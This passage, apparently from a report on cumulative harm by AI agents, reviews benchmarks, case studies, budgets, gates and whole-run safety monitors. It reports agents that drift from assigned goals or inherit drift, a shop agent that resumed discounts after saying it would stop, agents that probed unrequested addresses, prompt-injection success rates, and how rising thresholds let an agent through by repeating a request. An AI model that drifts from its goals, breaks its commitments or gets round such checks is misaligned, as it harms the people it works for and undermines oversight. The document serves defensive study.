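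The damage is hard to measure. Laban and colleagues tried several general-purpose measures on 9,851 documents that their own specialised programs had already scored. About 4,600 of these were hard cases, where the edited document was within 20% of the original's length. The best measure on these was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, but its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores (1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order). Simple measures of text overlap reached about 0.40. They penalised harmless rewording, while the model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked right.

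Checking the result would be even harder in real work. The benchmark can compare the result with the original, but someone who asks for a ledger in euros has no correct euro ledger to compare it with. An edited file can also get a near-perfect score and still fail at the one thing that matters. *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits to Word files, describes a page-numbering task where the edited file passed a similarity check with a threshold of 0.999, but most of the human judges rejected it.

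### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% of 10,000-token ones. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving the model tools to run code and edit files lowered the score to 68.3. The three other models in that comparison also did worse with the tools, though the tools were basic.

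Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial products can add checks and specialised tools that the experiment left out. This limits what the scores mean for a finished product, but the checks would have to overcome the measurement problem above.

The scores also no longer reflect what the best models can do, because stronger models have followed GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. The final score for OpenAI's GPT models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in sixteen months, so current models probably lose much less. Whether the losses still come mainly in large drops is a separate question, and it matters more for the choice of guard.

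### Code that gets harder to change

Harm may be more likely to build up in software. A program can pass all its tests and still become more tangled with every change, until nobody can change it safely.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent got new requirements and had to extend its earlier code without seeing the tests. The study measured two signs of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Such functions are hard to understand and test.

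Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By comparison, erosion rose over time in 53% of 473 programs from public repositories.

On average, erosion rose by 2.6 percentage points per stage. A reviewer who rejected only increases above 5 points would let a typical stage through every time, and after eight stages the total would be up by about 18 points. This is the clearest case of accumulating harm among these studies. (The human repositories rose by about 0.5 points per sampled change, but a sampled change and a new stage are different amounts of work, so that comparison is rough.)

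Giving the agents a list of bad habits to avoid made their code cleaner at the start but mostly didn't slow its decline. GPT-5.5's average erosion was 0.21 with the list, compared with 0.49 without it, but still rose from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it started with.

Repeatedly asking an agent to tidy up code doesn't seem to help much either. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five models on repeated requests to improve existing code. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added code and connections between its parts, with little gain in quality.

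### Does messy code hurt the next agent?

Rising erosion is a harm only if it makes later work worse. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a paired design. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from code produced by its own earlier changes. The task and tests were the same both times, so the starting code was the only planned difference.

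| Starting code in the agent's version | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents succeeded 14 points less often on their own code, where success means completing the new task with every earlier test still passing. The gap disappeared when that code passed all the earlier tests. Nearly all of the gap came from earlier mistakes that nobody had fixed. If success means only completing the new task, the overall gap is 5.6 points.

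That looks like sudden failure with lasting effects. At some step the agent breaks something, and later agents rarely repair it. The study is good evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally a worse base for further work. It is weaker evidence about slow decay, because each sequence had only three changes, and the typical developer's change was 17 lines long. Erosion that adds no work by the third change might still add a lot by the thirtieth. Until somebody measures how much it adds, an erosion budget would, like the *Titan*'s hit counter, track a total with no known limit.

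A check after each step should work better for code, because a broken test is much easier to detect than a garbled recipe. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, found that it does. They gave six older models 542 small programming tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. Losses were worst after requests to validate inputs or accept new kinds of input, so the chance of a failure depended on the type of step.

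They then added a check that reran the earlier tests after each change. If a test failed, the model went back to the last working version and tried once more. The final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This was the only remedy they tried that helped all six models. The improvement is probably close to a best case, because real projects rarely have tests for everything that matters.

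### A shop that gave away its profits

Money is easier to count than tangled code. In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system.

Customers of a shop run by an AI agent found that they could talk the agent into discounts. It gave some items away and offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $1.00 to $0.25. A guard that blocks only loss-making sales would allow this sale, but hundreds like it might not cover the shop's other costs. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them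 again.

The concessions are an example of cumulative harm, but they caused only part of the loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, and the steepest drop came when the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Comparing each sale price with the purchase price would have caught that. The natural safeguard against the rest of the loss would have been a monthly limit on the total value of discounts.

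Anthropic ran a second phase later that year with newer models and a second agent acting as the manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the shop began to make money. However, the manager agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. A budget for discounts alone would have shown a large improvement and missed these losses. It would need to include every way of giving money away, just as a worker's noise dose has to include the noise from every machine.

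Together, the two phases show that an agent can keep making small concessions after someone has pointed out the problem. Both are case studies of a single business with no comparison group, so they can't show how common this is.

### Errors that stay in memory

Many agents store notes between sessions, such as a customer's address or an instruction never to email a certain client. If the address changes and the agent keeps using the old one, that single error causes a small harm in every later session. By contrast, an agent that shows one customer's details to another causes sudden harm, and one that gradually stops following the email instruction has changed its behaviour.

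*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tested these problems on five small models that can run on a single graphics card. It used 120 scripted episodes of 5 to 25 turns, with 24 episodes for each of five risks. The table shows the share of episodes that each of three models passed.

| Risk | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an outdated fact | 71% | 75% | 75% |
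| Choosing wrongly between conflicting facts | 58% | 83% | 79% |
| Revealing information to the wrong user | 4% | 38% | 42% |
| Using a fact after its deletion | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Breaking an earlier instruction | 100% | 92% | 88% |

The 4% means that the smallest model passed one of the 24 episodes about private information. The model did not necessarily leak something in the other 23, because the standard scoring counts a refusal to act as a failure, even where refusing was the safe choice.

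Pass rates fell for all but the smallest model as the episodes got harder. The harder episodes were longer, but they also had more distractions and more changes to the stored facts, so length may not be the cause. Filtering the stored notes, for instance by keeping only the most recent, did worse than no filtering, possibly because an old instruction can still be in force.

The test doesn't show which of the three patterns is most common, because it scores each episode once and doesn't follow an error through later sessions. Models this small are also much less capable than the ones companies use for serious work. The results are most useful as a list of errors to look for.

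### Agents that lose sight of the goal

Changes in an agent's behaviour during a run are probably the most worrying pattern, because a safety test at the start would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves at the end. In one form, which researchers call goal drift, the agent moves away from the goal it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured a different goal, such as higher profits, but never an order to switch. The drift score measures how much less of the budget went to stocks that fit the original goal than in a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

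When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A more forceful instruction reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but all four drifted to some degree.

The drift score adds up all investments so far, so it can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose an agent invests perfectly for 15 quarters, then in quarter 16 switches entirely to the wrong stocks and stays with them, with the same budget each quarter. Its drift score is 0.06 after quarter 16, 0.25 after quarter 20 and 0.5 after quarter 30.

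In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a score based on the current portfolio. Every newer model stayed at zero drift for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted as before. On this test at least, the original problem had largely disappeared within a year.

Drift came back when a newer model took over a run from an older one. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave another model the full record and the original goal. Several models that had not drifted on their own continued the drift. Some identified the correct goal but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments in the trading simulation.

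A long record can also keep an agent pursuing a goal that no longer applies. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal. In both experiments, the content of the agent's record seems to have mattered more than the number of steps.

*ContextEcho* (2026) used a good method for separating these effects from the difficulty of the work. The researchers saved the model's context at several points in 57 real coding sessions, then asked the same model test questions from each point. Even leading models drifted from their usual manner as assistants. That drift may be harmless, but the same method could test whether an agent's willingness to break a rule changes during a run.

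The evidence on goal drift comes mostly from simulations that deliberately pressure agents, and people's instructions in ordinary work are often much vaguer than those in the simulations. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports that recent models resist a single push away from their instructions, and argues that the greater risk is sustained pressure where nobody has spelled out the rules. Giving clear instructions is an easy precaution. Starting a fresh session may also help, but not if the new agent first reads a transcript in which the old one had already drifted.

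## Running budgets and whole-run monitors for AI agents

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its automated order router had 212 small customer orders to fill. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares, according to an October 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped them.

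A technician had not copied a new program to one of the router's eight servers, and that server began running code that Knight had not used since 2003. The old code had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the router when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. Seven years later the server kept trading on customer orders that were already full.

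A firm-wide running total could still have limited the damage. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that would push their total exposure past a preset limit. Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked that account to any automatic control on outgoing orders. Staff could see the positions on a screen, but the screen raised no alarm. By the time they stopped the router, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own, a total of more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

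AI agents can build up losses in the same way through purchases, refunds and database changes. But their actions are harder to add up than share trades because some are easy to undo and others are permanent.

### The irreversibility budget

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging each action for the loss that would remain after every possible cancellation, refund and repair. In the paper's example, a company has fifty purchasing agents. Each is responsible for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 in a trading day. One morning, a supplier's price alert gives all fifty agents a good reason to buy at once.

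Before an order goes out, a pricing service estimates how much the company would still lose after recovering what it can. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies, so the charge is set at 52% of the order's value, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. A typical $15,000 order carries a charge of $7,800, although its average loss is $3,750.

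Agents cannot influence the charge. A registry identifies the type of action from the tool and interface the agent calls, so an agent cannot label a final payment as refundable. Unrecognised actions get the highest charge that could apply.

The software then checks the charge against three ledgers, one each for the agent, its workflow and the tenant, meaning the company that owns them all. With made-up balances, the check for a $15,000 order might look like this:

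| Ledger | Budget | Used so far | With the new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $40,000 | $12,000 | $19,800 |
| Workflow | $120,000 | $90,000 | $97,800 |
| Tenant | $250,000 | $245,000 | $252,800 |

The agent and its workflow have plenty of budget left, but the order would overdraw the tenant's ledger, so the software refuses it. If all three had enough left, the software would reserve $7,800 on each of them in a single step. Without that, two agents could each see that the last $8,000 was available and both spend it. The reservation becomes permanent when the order goes through, and the software releases it if somebody cancels the order.

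### Fifty agents, then a thousand

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the purchasing example 300 times for each setting, both with individual limits alone and with the shared budget. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of what the company can tolerate.

| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

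Individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with fifty, every run exceeded the tolerated loss even though every order was within its agent's limit. The shared budget kept all 300 runs within the tolerated loss.

The middle column grows mostly because twenty times as many agents lose twenty times as much while the tolerance stays at $250,000. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how the budget behaves than about how often real companies face this problem. The figure of 0.48 is the average loss, 25% of the orders' value, divided by the 52% charged for them in a full ledger. The company gives up about half of its tolerance to cover orders that turn out worse than average.

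Dividing the $250,000 equally among the agents would also cap the total, but each would get $5,000, less than the charge for one typical order.

A circuit breaker halts all the agents once the observed loss reaches the limit, which is too late to keep losses within it. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered them immediately, and 2.2 times when it registered them 50 time steps late. Many losses take longer than that to show up. For example, a company may learn only weeks later that a supplier will not take back the goods.

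### Wrong prices and refused orders

The budget limits the sum of the charges, so it limits the real loss only if the charges are accurate. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerated loss. Halving the charges lets through twice as many orders, which raises the average loss from 0.48 to about 0.96 of the tolerance, so ordinary variation is enough to push a run over it. Doubling the budget has the same effect, and in the simulation 33% of runs exceeded the tolerated loss.

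At four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. Somebody will complain about that within a day, but nobody notices a charge that is too low until the losses arrive, which is a good reason to err on the high side.

Correlated losses are harder to price. If the event that makes every agent buy also makes the goods hard to return, the usual recovery rate no longer applies. In a test where recovery fell from 75% to 25%, the average loss on a $15,000 order rose to $11,250, but the ledger still charged $7,800. The real loss exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed them all within budget.

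Raising the charges as soon as the rush begins would help, but the rush has to be detected very quickly. It lasted 50 time steps, and with a detection delay of only five, 39% of runs still went over budget. A delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. Fifty agents together propose about 2.5 orders per step during the rush, so they have placed about 25 by the tenth step, and even an empty ledger has room for only 32 typical orders.

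To check whether real agents act together like this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When different agents encountered the same planted instruction in a shared document, an average of 84% of them took the same external action. These were deliberate attacks in test environments, but agents built on the same model and reading the same news could plausibly also behave alike.

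The budget also blocks useful work. In the simulation, it allowed all the routine orders before the rush and 14% of those during it. The budget then ran out, and routine orders had to wait for the next period. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget reduced the harm that one runaway workflow did to the others. A workflow that was running normally completed 89% of its work instead of 48%.

Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure. These approvals draw on a separate, recorded allowance, and the original budget does not change. An auditor can then see how much of the exposure came from exceptions, which is hard to reconstruct if managers raise the limit each time.

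### A toll for every action

The insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen prices actions differently, by comparing each with a safer version of itself. The safe version of paying an invoice is to draft the payment for approval, and that of deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the toll on an action as

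toll = risk of the action − risk of its safe version

where risk is a cautious measure of the eventual loss. The contract fixes the safe versions in advance, so an operator cannot later choose a comparison that makes an action look cheap.

Nobody knows exactly how much harm each action does, so the gate adds a high estimate of it to a running total with a budget of *B*₀. If the next estimate would push the total over the budget, the gate can block the action, substitute the safe version or refer the decision to a person.

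Chen proves that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the true tolls of all the executed actions add up to at most *B*₀. The gate keeps the sum of the estimated tolls within *B*₀, so if every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls also add up to at most *B*₀. The theorem assumes that all the estimates simultaneously meet this condition with probability 1 − *δ*.

That assumption is hard to meet. If each estimate independently has a 99% chance of being high enough, the chance that all of a hundred estimates are high enough is only 37%. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) divides the allowed error among the actions, so a 95% guarantee over 100 actions requires each estimate to be high enough with a probability of 99.95%. Establishing that for a rare and expensive action takes a lot of data. The usual statistical methods also assume that new actions resemble the old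 ones, which may stop being true once the agent adapts to the gate.

Chen notes that the theorem does not show that tolls make an agent safer overall. An agent deterred from one action by its toll may switch to a worse action that the tolls do not cover, or stop working altogether.

### What a larger budget allows

To test the gate, Chen collected 360 sequences of database actions proposed by three models and replayed each sequence with different budgets. There was no loss with budgets up to 5,250 units. At 6,250, the average loss was $227, but no agent had destroyed any data. At 6,500, agents carried out destructive actions in 53% of the sequences, and the average loss rose to $947.

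The jump came because deleting one table carries a toll of about 6,400 units. If the budget was smaller than that, the gate blocked every table deletion, as a trigger threshold would. If it was larger, the gate let an agent use nearly all of it on a single deletion. A company that never wants an agent to delete a table should block that action separately, regardless of how much of the budget is left.

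The curve for refunds was smoother. Chen simulated a customer-service desk with five kinds of request and also counted refusing a legitimate customer as a loss, so a gate that refused everything could not score well.

| Budget | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

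Raising the budget from 400 to 700 units releases another 14% of the agent's authority and nearly triples the loss. A company could sensibly set its budget using a curve like this drawn from its own records, but not from these five made-up scenarios.

### A threshold that rises after each warning

Most companies do not have prices for their agents' actions, but they can count the actions. *RATION*, by Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), counts the tool calls in a task, the calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets the threshold for each count at a level that 95% of earlier harmless runs of similar tasks stayed under. A count can reveal harm that no single action shows. For example, an agent with permission to restart a server could keep it offline all day by restarting it repeatedly.

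When a call would take a count past its threshold, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The threshold then rises by half, and the agent may propose the same call again. A threshold that starts at 8 changes rises to 12, then 18, then 27, and after six warnings it is about 91 changes, or 11.4 times its starting value (1.5⁶).

This keeps interruptions rare. An agent that makes 1,000 changes gets 12 warnings, compared with 125 if a warning came after every eighth change. That helps on long, legitimate tasks, because people and agents both tend to say yes without much thought when a question comes up constantly. But no number of changes stops the agent permanently, and the threshold rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the hazard.

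Within one task, this is a creeping limit. It is less serious than the ones at NASA or Boeing because the counts cover only that task, and the next task starts again from the reference. It could become more serious if a company recalculated its thresholds from recent runs, including those that had gone over a threshold after a warning. The reference would then rise as the agents' counts rose. Calculating the thresholds from a fixed set of reviewed runs would avoid this.

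RATION also strictly enforces limits that do not rise, such as a maximum of three emails or $200 per transfer stated in the user's request. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another and measured how often hidden instructions in files or web pages made the agent do what an attacker wanted.

| Controls | Attacks that succeed, AgentDyn benchmark | Attacks that succeed, DTap benchmark (telecom) |
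|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions, from the user's request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also the rising thresholds | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The firm limits provided most of the protection. The rising thresholds helped on AgentDyn, but the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks under attack (57.3% instead of 63.6%). They stopped no further attacks on DTap. Their limited effect fits their design, since an agent can get past them by repeating its request.

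The table covers attacks, but slow harm often starts with an ordinary obstacle. In a separate test, agents looked for a web page that did not exist. Without a guard, 83% of runs became unsafe, for instance because the agent began probing addresses nobody had asked it to visit. The best of the other defences reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. The percentages are consistent with only a dozen runs, so the exact figures matter little, but a count should catch this kind of gradual escalation.

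A rising threshold seems reasonable for a warning about unusual activity, but it is a poor way to limit payments or deletions. For those, an agent should need someone else's permission to exceed the original budget.

### Judging the run when actions have no price

For some harms, a budget fails whether it counts actions or weights them by expected harm. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, copies it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each step is routine and none is obviously harmful, but together they publish a confidential document. It is also impossible to estimate an edit's harm in advance when, as in DELEGATE-52, most edits do almost no damage and a few ruin much of the document. A monitor that reads the trajectory can at least look for harmful combinations of steps, as in the file-sharing example.

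In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that assesses a run only once it is complete. One language model condenses the trajectory into 16 lists of numbers, and another reads this summary with the original text and estimates the probability that the run was unsafe. The training examples are labeled only as safe or unsafe runs, with no label for the step that went wrong.

On three sets of recorded agent runs, a version built on an eight-billion-parameter model classified 92% to 93% of runs correctly. On the set where it improved most on earlier methods, it found 87% of the unsafe runs. Hong and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate in their main results, only accuracy. If half the runs in that set were unsafe, the figures would imply false alarms on about 4% of the safe ones.

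Reading everything before deciding helps most with long records. As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score on a long-context safety test fell only from 79% to 76%. The score of a monitor that takes notes as it reads fell from 78% to 55%, probably because it had to choose what to write down before reading the rest. But TRACE reports the public link only after it has been created, so it suits work that takes effect only at the end, such as a batch of payments or a code change that waits for approval.

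### Stopping a run before the harm

*DreamGuard*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), assesses each action before the agent takes it. It keeps a summary of the run in a fixed-size memory, so each step needs no more computation in a long run than in a short one, and a decision takes about 25 milliseconds. A small neural network uses this summary and the proposed action to predict the run's next state. It then gives one score for immediate danger and another for the risk that the run is heading towards a hazard a few steps later.

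A single slightly worrying step means little, so DreamGuard tracks the second score with an exponentially weighted moving average, the same calculation as in the trend test for machine readings. It blocks an action when the score for immediate danger is high and puts it on hold when the combined score is high.

Lin and colleagues set these thresholds using the highest score in each safe run. This controls the share of safe runs with a false alarm, which is what matters to users. If a monitor instead had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 39% of safe 50-step runs would trigger one.

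| Test set | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (risk builds up) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

DreamGuard's result on SafetyDrift is the most relevant to slow harm and the easiest to overrate. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one miss and one false alarm. DreamGuard also learned from other SafetyDrift runs. Its false-alarm rate was about three to eight times as high on the other test sets, which were new to it. A company would need to recalibrate the thresholds on its own agents' work.

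How early DreamGuard intervened also varied. On SafetyDrift, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96% of the unsafe runs, 3.6 steps ahead on average. On ASSE-Security, where the danger is mostly immediate, it did so in 35%. Stopping the hazardous action itself is early enough when the hazard is sudden.

The memory mainly helped the monitor avoid false alarms. Without it, the monitor flagged every unsafe run in ASSE-Security but also 74% of the safe ones. A step that looks suspicious on its own often makes sense in light of earlier steps.

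Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when unsafe runs are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand is unsafe and a company checks 10,000 runs with the ASSE-Security rates. The monitor would catch about 8 of the 10 unsafe runs and raise about 980 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. With the SafetyDrift rates, about one in forty would be real. Staff could not investigate every alarm, so the first response to a hold would have to be something that takes little effort, such as a second automatic check.

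### Too early or too late

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured whether general-purpose language models can intervene at the right time. They had a model write 1,139 runs in which a hazard develops, then marked two points in each. The first is the earliest sign of trouble, such as a notice that the files in a folder are critical assets. The second is the step that makes the harm irreversible, such as a command to delete those files without confirmation. A monitor reads the run turn by turn and should interrupt between the two points.

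GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, interrupted at the right time and named the right type of risk in 41% of runs. It interrupted before any sign of trouble in 31% of runs. Across all the models, 47% of interruptions were too early and fewer than 1% were too late.

The low figure for late interruptions doesn't by itself show that a monitor works well. Every run in the benchmark contains a hazard, so a monitor that always stopped the agent at the first turn would never be late. Early interruptions are the benchmark's closest equivalent to false alarms, and a company would soon switch off a monitor that stopped half its agents' work for no visible reason.

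Many of these early interruptions seem to be reactions to single words. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions moved into the right window, compared with only 27 of QwQ-32B's, although the two models had interrupted too early about equally often. Most of the models tested are now well behind the best available, so the 41% probably understates what a good monitor could do today. Replacing words is still a useful test, because a monitor that reacts to them will also miss a hazard that develops without any alarming words, such as an autoclave that somebody has set too hot.

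### Who keeps the total?

A running total works only if it includes all the relevant actions. RATION's counts cover a single task, and DreamGuard's memory covers a single run. An agent that gives away $50 in each of a thousand separate conversations would look harmless in every one of them.

Chen's tolls are less effective when a company splits its exposure across accounts. Within one account, the toll can rise with the total exposure so far. If the cumulative toll is the square of the exposure, a refund of 10 units incurs a toll of 100. Two refunds of 5 through the same account incur tolls of 25 and then 75, which also total 100. If the two refunds go through different accounts, each incurs a toll of 25, and the total is only 50. Chen therefore recommends defining an account by the legal entity, a rolling period and the type of action, and combining the accounts of companies under the same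 control.

Every agent has to reach a shared account before acting, even when agents run on computers in different countries, and an outage would stop all of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that a company can instead let each site keep its own ledger and reconcile them later, but then two sites can spend the same money. Such ledgers are useful for monitoring but cannot enforce a limit. A reasonable compromise is to give each site a small allowance that it can spend without contacting the central account, which holds the rest.

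Usually nobody keeps a running total across companies. Knight could have added up its own positions, but no broker can see its competitors' combined orders. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated traders at many firms reacted to one another, and US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Agents from a hundred companies could similarly drain a shared resource while each stayed within its own budget. Only someone who receives information from all of them could notice, which in practice means a regulator or an industry body.

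### Reporting harm that builds up

The main European channel for such information is the AI Act's *Article 73*, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Act, this requirement starts on 2 August 2026. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025 and took comments until 7 November.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidelines miss cumulative harm because they assume that one system causes an incident through one event. They cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the owners. They also cite a cyberattack that its operators had divided into harmless-looking tasks for an AI agent, none of which would clearly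 have been reportable. They want the guidelines to cover harm from several events and several systems, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers file reports. Their criticism applies to final guidelines only where the Commission kept the draft's approach.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than the criticism implies. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers any incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. If an agent's small errors slowly ruined a patient's treatment, the provider would have to report the result.

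The larger gap is in harm that never becomes serious for any one person. If a pricing agent overcharges two million customers by €3 each, the total is €6 million, but no single customer has a serious loss. The word "serious" then acts as a trigger threshold on each case, and the authorities may never receive the figures they would need to add up. The flash crash is a weaker example because people noticed it within minutes, and the difficulty was working out which firms had contributed.

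One remedy would be to require regular totals of smaller incidents as well as reports of serious ones. Each quarter, a provider could state how many refunds, deletions or wrong charges its agents had to reverse, and the money involved. The reports would need a shared vocabulary for models, tools and types of harm. The FAA's records of the MD-11 bearings lacked a shared vocabulary.
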